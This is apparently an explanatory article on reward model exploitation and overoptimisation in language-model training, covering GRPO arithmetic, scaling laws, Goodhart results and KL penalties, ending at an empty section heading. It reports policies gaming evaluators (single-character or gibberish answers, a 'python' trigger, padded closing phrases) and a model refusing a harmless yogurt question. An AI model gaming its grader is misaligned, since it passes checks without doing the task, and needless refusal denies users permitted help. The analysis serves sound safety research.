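# Reward model exploitation and uncertainty collapse in optimised pipelines

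## What does it mean to train a model against a learned evaluator?

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train them further on their own responses. The model answers a prompt, something grades the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. This training needs more grades than people can provide, so developers often use a second model as the grader. Reward model exploitation occurs when the model in training scores higher because of the second model's errors rather than because its answers are better.

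The policy is the model being trained, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The learned evaluator is the model that grades those responses. Its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that is impractical to measure directly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how the score can diverge from that quality. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the reward model used in training rewarded the refusal. A second reward model, not used in training, penalised it.

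### Reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In their example from a public dataset, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources. The user prefers the second answer. The comparison records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the greater length or the cautious tone.

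To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores a little further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes them together more strongly.

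The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same 73%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. It ranks responses to the same prompt, and a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is good.

### LLM judges and rubrics

A general-purpose language model can also grade responses under written instructions. This LLM judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to questions in medicine and science. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and labelled each by importance. Each label had a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight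 of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

A rubric with one criterion of each kind has a total weight of 2.9, so a response that meets all but the important criterion earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. In a variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This variant gave the strongest results overall, with a relative gain of up to 31% on a medical benchmark over a judge that rated responses without a rubric.

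Grading with a rubric is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with about seven criteria each, where judging cost about $12 for 50 steps. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and factual accuracy remained unmet. A rubric divides the grading into smaller decisions, but a language model still makes each one, and the rubric may omit something that matters.

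Model-based verifiers perform a narrower task, comparing a response with a known correct answer. They are used mostly in mathematics and science, where a simple text-matching program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

### Selecting the best of n

The simplest way to use an evaluator is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1, the user receives the fourth. If the 2.1 is a mistake by the evaluator, the user still receives that response, and a larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes a response the evaluator overrates.

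Selection shifts the distribution of responses that users see. KL divergence measures this shift by averaging the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, over responses drawn from the new distribution. It is zero when nothing has changed, and natural logarithms give it in nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the exact formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 4 responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, from 16 about 1.8 and from 1,000 about 5.9.

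### One step of GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each step starts with a group of responses to the same prompt. For example, in a group of eight, the evaluator might give two responses a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by the group size, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for each rewarded response and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the others. Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

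The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two rewarded responses and lowers it for the other six, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much each update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability. The original method also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that current recipes for training on checkable answers mostly omit this penalty.

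The size of the push depends on how many responses in the group earn a reward:

| Rewarded responses out of eight | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the evaluator was right. A wrong answer that the evaluator accepts receives the same +1.73 as a correct one, and if it is the only accepted answer in its group, it receives +2.65. When all eight responses earn the reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if all eight are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false positives.

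### Gold reward, noise and exploitation

To detect exploitation, researchers need a second measure of quality that training never uses, called the gold reward. In practice it is the best measure available, which may fall well short of the truth. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used GPT-4o to grade mathematics answers, after a check of 1,000 of its verdicts showed close agreement with human ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward the proxy gap.

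A gap alone does not establish exploitation, because every evaluator makes mistakes. Exploitation depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors, which affect correct or incorrect answers regardless of what else the response contains, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the prompt and response.

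If an evaluator wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours correct answers. Because the errors are random, the policy can't collect more mistaken rewards by writing in a particular way. The errors mostly slow training, though Gupta and Joshi add that they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

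Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues altered a perfect checker for arithmetic problems to also accept any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

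The same distinction applies to reward models with continuous scores. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Selecting for higher proxy reward then yields half the apparent improvement, but expected gold reward still always rises with proxy reward. In their experiments, gold reward rose and later fell, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain the decline.

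### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Developers normally test an evaluator on a fixed set of responses before they train against it. For reward models, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four and guessing scores 25%. Scores on this benchmark predict fairly well how useful a reward model will be for best-of-n selection, but they are a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning results could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top scorer on the benchmark was not always the best choice for training.

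Huang and colleagues report a sharper failure with a small language model that they fine-tuned to verify mathematics answers. On responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a policy against a combination of the rule-based checker and the fine-tuned verifier. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. Many of the policy's responses were now a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. Training with the verifier as it was before fine-tuning showed no such divergence, even though that version was less accurate on the test set. The best policy trained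 with it scored 57.3% across several mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the best policy trained with the fine-tuned version.

The test set contained another model's attempts at solutions, where a lone bracket would have been rare, if it appeared at all. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator that errs only on one odd pattern, found in 0.1% of test responses, is 99.9% accurate. If training raises the pattern to 90% of the policy's output, the same evaluator is 10% accurate, even though its parameters have not changed. Test accuracy is an average over the responses in the test set, but training replaces those with the policy's own responses and favours the ones that score highest, including those that do so by mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of predictive quality the reward-model generalisation gap.

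*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore defines accuracy relative to a stated distribution of responses, and warns that benchmark figures may mislead when the policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's. Accuracy can vary widely between distributions even without an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They also note that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. One response is to keep retraining the evaluator. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that updates the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

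### What "uncertainty collapse" covers

If an evaluator can fail without its test set revealing the problem, other signs of uncertainty in the system become more valuable. "Uncertainty collapse" is an umbrella term for the loss of these signs and has no settled technical definition. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) uses "epistemic uncertainty collapse" more narrowly, for a decline in measured uncertainty as models grow larger. In training against a learned evaluator, the term covers three separate things, each with its own measure.

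**The policy's outputs lose variety.** Policy entropy measures this variety as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its own outputs. A policy that chooses evenly among four answers has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, use entropy to compare how each stage of training changes a model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself, because maximising average reward can concentrate a policy on a few outputs even when many are valid.

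**The policy's confidence stops matching its accuracy.** A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A policy can have low entropy and still be well calibrated. One that always names Paris as the capital of France, with full confidence, is perfectly calibrated on that question. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) attributes part of language models' overconfidence to human annotators, who tended to mark down expressions of uncertainty in the comparisons used to train reward models. The design of the reward can have a similar effect. In *UCPO* (2026), a fixed partial reward for admitting uncertainty failed on easier tasks, where the larger reward for correct answers outweighed it.

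**Evaluators can all misjudge an answer in the same way.** Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the scores that several evaluators give the same response, often expressed as a standard deviation. This spread can be informative. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) found that reward models trained independently on the same preference data can differ substantially. But the spread reveals only errors that the evaluators don't all share. If three reward models score a bad response at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, the spread gives some warning, but if all three score it at 1.8, the spread is zero and gives no warning. LLM judges share many of their mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

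## How far can optimisation go before true quality falls?

An imperfect evaluator can still improve a policy if optimisation stops in time. Gold reward typically rises with proxy reward at first, then levels off and falls. The turning point depends on the evaluator, its training data and the optimisation method.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern systematically in 2022. They used a gold model in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They call the stage where the gold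 score falls overoptimisation.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. But from 30,000 samples, the same proxy picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

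To describe the averages, the researchers used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, then:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast gold reward rises early on, and β reflects how fast the gains erode. Each method has its own pair of values. The researchers found these formulas by trying out curves, not from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because it implies an infinite slope there.

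### Where the peak lies

Gold reward R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of gold reward is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is βd. Gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

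The following coefficients are invented for illustration:

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4.0 nats | 7.4 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence when the gain is gone | 16 nats | 55 nats |

In the best-of-n column, 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. A developer who draws 60,000 responses instead gets a gain of 0.66 and uses 400 times as much compute.

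The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. Lowering β by a fifth in both columns moves the best-of-n peak from 4 to 6.3 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to 20. A small error in estimating β can therefore produce a large error in the KL budget.

A KL budget that suits one method is also a poor guide to the other. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.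 KL divergence doesn't measure training time either, and the fall in true quality can be abrupt when measured in training steps.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models could be optimised further before true quality fell. In both methods β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while the α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one.

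Policy size had little effect on how far optimisation could go before the gold score fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is weak evidence about much larger policies because the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the evaluator.

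Their formula also estimates the possible benefit of retraining the reward model during optimisation. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain is larger by βd log k. With the illustrative values above, four stages would add 1.9 at the distance where a single stage peaks. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stage distances add up to d. The researchers did not test the estimate.

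These curves leave out a further source of error, the gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

### Why noise alone does not cause a fall

If the proxy is gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the noise shrinks the gains from optimisation but never reverses them. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score x is then:

E[gold | proxy = x] = μ + (x − μ − ν) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

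Here μ is the average gold reward and ν is the average noise. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality, so it is never negative.

Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less gold reward than the one before. Suppose that the proxy score is gold reward plus noise, each with a variance of 1. Choosing the best of 10 responses by proxy score then raises expected gold reward by 1.09, the best of 100 by 1.77 and the best of 1,000 by 2.29.

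True quality may fall because the proxy's error depends on quality, so that the responses it overrates most also tend to be worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out the case where gold reward and error are normally distributed, without assuming they are independent. If gold reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, gold reward changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) per point of proxy reward. This is negative when c is below −a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers gold reward by a quarter of a point. Gold reward can't fall this way when it varies more than the error does, because the covariance then can't be below −a.

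Even so, the relation in this model is a straight line, so gold reward either always rises or always falls as the proxy increases. For gold reward to rise and then fall, the relation would have to change as scores increase.

Gao and colleagues suggest how that could happen. Suppose that longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the proxy continues to reward extra length even though it no longer helps. The researchers attribute most of the β term to such failures outside the range of the training data. They attribute the shortfall in α (the amount by which gold reward trails the proxy from the beginning) to ordinary noise.

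### How much gain the preference data can support

The 2022 formulas relate gold reward to KL divergence, but not to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

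Their model treats training as a problem of selection. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. The trained policy can use the M comparisons to choose a relevant response, but it must stay within K nats of a starting policy whose choices are unrelated to reward. Under these conditions:

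gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once for each quantity in the minimum.

Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed around the average with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality for KL divergence then limits the gain from a KL budget of K to K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

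A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of which are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields an average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the 2pM relevant ones. The expected maximum of m normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log m). Setting m = 2pM gives the second bound, except for the added 1, which covers small cases.

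A simple procedure comes close to this upper bound by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing each with every other, and picking the highest-ranked relevant one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large budgets the procedure is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward each could reach by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. A curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when noise had flipped a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

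The evidence for the square root is less firm. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the square root (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

Either form implies that more data increases the gain only slightly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises it by 2.7%. Doubling the gain achievable with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. The useful KL budget should match log(pM), so each doubling of the data raises it by only 0.69 nats.

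This law caps gains but does not imply that gold reward will fall, because the bound stays flat once K exceeds log(pM). The experiments likewise fit the height of each peak and do not model what happens after it.

The proof includes a proxy that never causes gold reward to decline. It scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response the comparisons give no information about gets an average score. Expected gold reward therefore equals expected proxy reward for any policy that optimisation might produce, and raising one raises the other until the information runs out. In this model, limited data alone produces a plateau. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy scores some responses higher than its data justify. A reward model does this when it extends a preference for length to answers longer than any it was trained on.

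### At most one peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and similar methods, expected gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. A developer who has found a peak therefore won't find a second, higher one by optimising further. They call the point at which expected gold reward starts to fall the hacking threshold.

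The argument replaces proxy scores with ranks. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that the proxy scores lower than a given response. Without selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n changes its density to nuⁿ⁻¹, which shifts steadily towards 1 as n grows. If gold reward rises with u and then drops near the top, increasing n moves the selected responses through the region of high gold reward only once.

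Suppose, for example, that gold reward equals u − u¹⁰⁰. The proxy then ranks responses correctly up to about the 95th percentile, but gold reward drops to zero at the very top. Expected gold reward under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100):

| Responses drawn | KL divergence | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.09 |

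True quality starts to fall after n = 10. By n = 100 the whole benefit of selection is gone, even though the proxy judges 95% of the starting policy's responses correctly.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded gold reward. If gold reward rises, falls and rises again with proxy rank, gold reward under best-of-n can peak and later reach a trough as n increases. The theorem's conclusion holds when gold reward changes direction only once with proxy rank.

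In that case, the effect of optimisation depends on the slope of gold reward at the two ends of the ranking. If it rises at both ends, more optimisation always helps, and if it falls at both, any optimisation hurts. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, optimisation helps up to a hacking threshold and hurts beyond it. In the opposite case, gold reward declines at first and improves later, which the researchers call reward grokking. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would miss the improvement.

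Finding the threshold requires both gold and proxy scores for a sample of responses. The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses these scores to find the n at which the slope of expected gold reward is zero. They tested it on small proxy reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where gold reward rose and then fell, the algorithm found the peak. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring responses but doesn't always pick the top one. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, gold reward was about 10% higher with the tuned version than with ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

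### Why almost every proxy can be exploited

A proxy with no hacking threshold would be simpler to use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected gold reward, and unhackable otherwise.

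They illustrate this with a robot that can clean three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only two of the rooms is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning both other rooms.

A language model's policy is a probability distribution, so it can also mix responses in any proportion. This makes the requirement far stricter. Consider three responses to one prompt:

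| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks all three correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a policy that always gives B has a gold reward of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.1, while a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has 0.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises proxy reward and lowers gold reward.

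The same argument applies in general. For any policy, some mixture of the best and worst policies has the same gold reward, and some mixture, possibly a different one, has the same proxy reward. In the table, B has the same gold reward as a mixture with 90% A, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with 10% A. Any mixture between these two, such as an even one, has a higher proxy reward than B but a lower gold reward. This is impossible only if the two proportions agree for every policy, which means that the proxy orders all policies exactly as the gold reward does. The only other exception is a reward that is the same for every policy, which cannot guide training.

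Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to policies that act independently at each step, where simple mixing is unavailable. The result also holds when only policies already close to optimal on the proxy are considered. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of possible policies is finite, as with the robot, but a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its set of possible policies is infinite.

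The definition is deliberately strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never visit the two policies in that order. In the three-response example, fully optimising the proxy leads to A, which is also the best response. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that raising the proxy never lowers true quality, but it does not imply that a particular training run will go wrong. The researchers conclude that developers have to restrict the set of policies, limit optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward.

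### When a limit on KL divergence fails

The most common restriction keeps the policy close to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. How well this works depends partly on how often the evaluator makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

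Suppose that the evaluator's error exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000 occurs once in a million responses, and such errors average 2,000. A policy that raises their frequency to 1 in 100 gains about 20 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original policy. Errors above 100,000 occur once in 10 billion responses and average 200,000. Raising their frequency to 1 in 10,000 gains the same 20 points with a divergence of only 0.0013 nats. Policies that favour even larger, rarer errors can achieve the same gain with an arbitrarily small divergence.

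The second policy leaves 99.99% of its responses almost unchanged, so true quality stays at its starting level while proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 20 points would require a KL divergence of at least 200 nats, and a KL limit would prevent it.

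They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets expected quality rise without bound. The result can fail without independence, even if errors average zero at each level of quality. In one of their examples, errors are large for responses of ordinary quality and absent for all others. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses, so expected quality stays bounded however hard one optimises.

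Dependence between error and true quality can also make heavy tails worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst responses. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives expected quality down to its minimum instead of back to the average. Surprisingly, quality falls faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail.

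The available tests suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on text from a chat model, but their distribution on random text was ambiguous. The smaller model's scores on random text were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have increased KL divergence by about 13 nats and average reward by only 0.026. They think that a dependence between error and quality explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, though they can't exclude heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models, which they did not test.

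Bounded scores, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, rule out this failure because no single response can earn an enormous reward, but they don't make a KL limit safe. A policy that uses a flawed pattern in every response must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) nats from the starting policy, where q is the probability that the starting policy produces the pattern. For a pattern found in 1 response out of 1,000, that is 6.9 nats, less than the 7.4 nats at the reinforcement learning peak in the earlier illustration. This minimum depends on how rare the pattern was at the start, regardless of whether it is good or bad, so a limit that lets the policy learn a rare good habit also lets it learn an equally rare exploit.

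### What a KL penalty does in practice

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty and found that it acted like early stopping. Penalised policies settled at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence their gold reward was no higher than an unpenalised policy's. Their proxy reward was higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

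If a penalty only determines where training stops, its value depends on stopping in the right place. With the illustrative reinforcement learning coefficients, the policy gains 1.36 in gold reward if it settles at 7.4 nats, but only 0.98 at 25 nats, and only 1.00 if a stronger penalty holds it to 1 nat. The proxy reward doesn't show which of these cases applies, so choosing the penalty well requires some measurement of gold reward.

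*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not correct the proxy. A KL penalty can also preserve faults that training would otherwise remove. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which training without a penalty made exploitation rarer than in the starting model. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it tied the policy to the starting model's mixture of correct answers and exploits.

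These drawbacks help explain why many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but warn that omitting it risks exploitation when the reward comes from a reward model or an LLM judge.

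## Why does optimisation settle on a few exploitable features?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. The penalty and the evaluator's scores together determine the policy that perfect training would produce. The formula for that policy shows how a small but consistent scoring error can come to dominate its output.

### From scores to probabilities

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of response y, and r(y) its proxy reward. Let β be the strength of the KL penalty (unrelated to the β in the formulas of Gao and colleagues). Training looks for the policy π that maximises:

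average r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves:

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

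Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared:

final odds = starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

Suppose that two answers to a medical question are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the evaluator scores one of them 0.5 higher because it ends with an offer of further help. With β = 0.1, the final odds are exp(5), or about 148 to 1. If these were the only two possible answers, the change would use just 0.65 nats of KL divergence. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty:

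| β | Final odds for a score difference of 0.5 | Share of the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

An overrated feature can become common even if it is rare at first. If 1% of the starting policy's answers end with the offer, and the offer adds 0.5 to an answer's score regardless of quality, tilting with β = 0.1 raises that share to 60%. A starting share of 10% would rise to 94%.

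A feature like a closing phrase also raises the score on every prompt, whereas good content, such as a correct diagnosis, often helps with only one question. The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so updates from all of them can reinforce the phrase.

GRPO can magnify even a tiny preference in the reward model. Suppose that four of eight otherwise identical responses contain a particular phrase and score 0.01 higher than the rest. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the four responses with the phrase an advantage of +1.00 and the others −1.00. A full-point difference would give the same advantages.

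### When the reference moves

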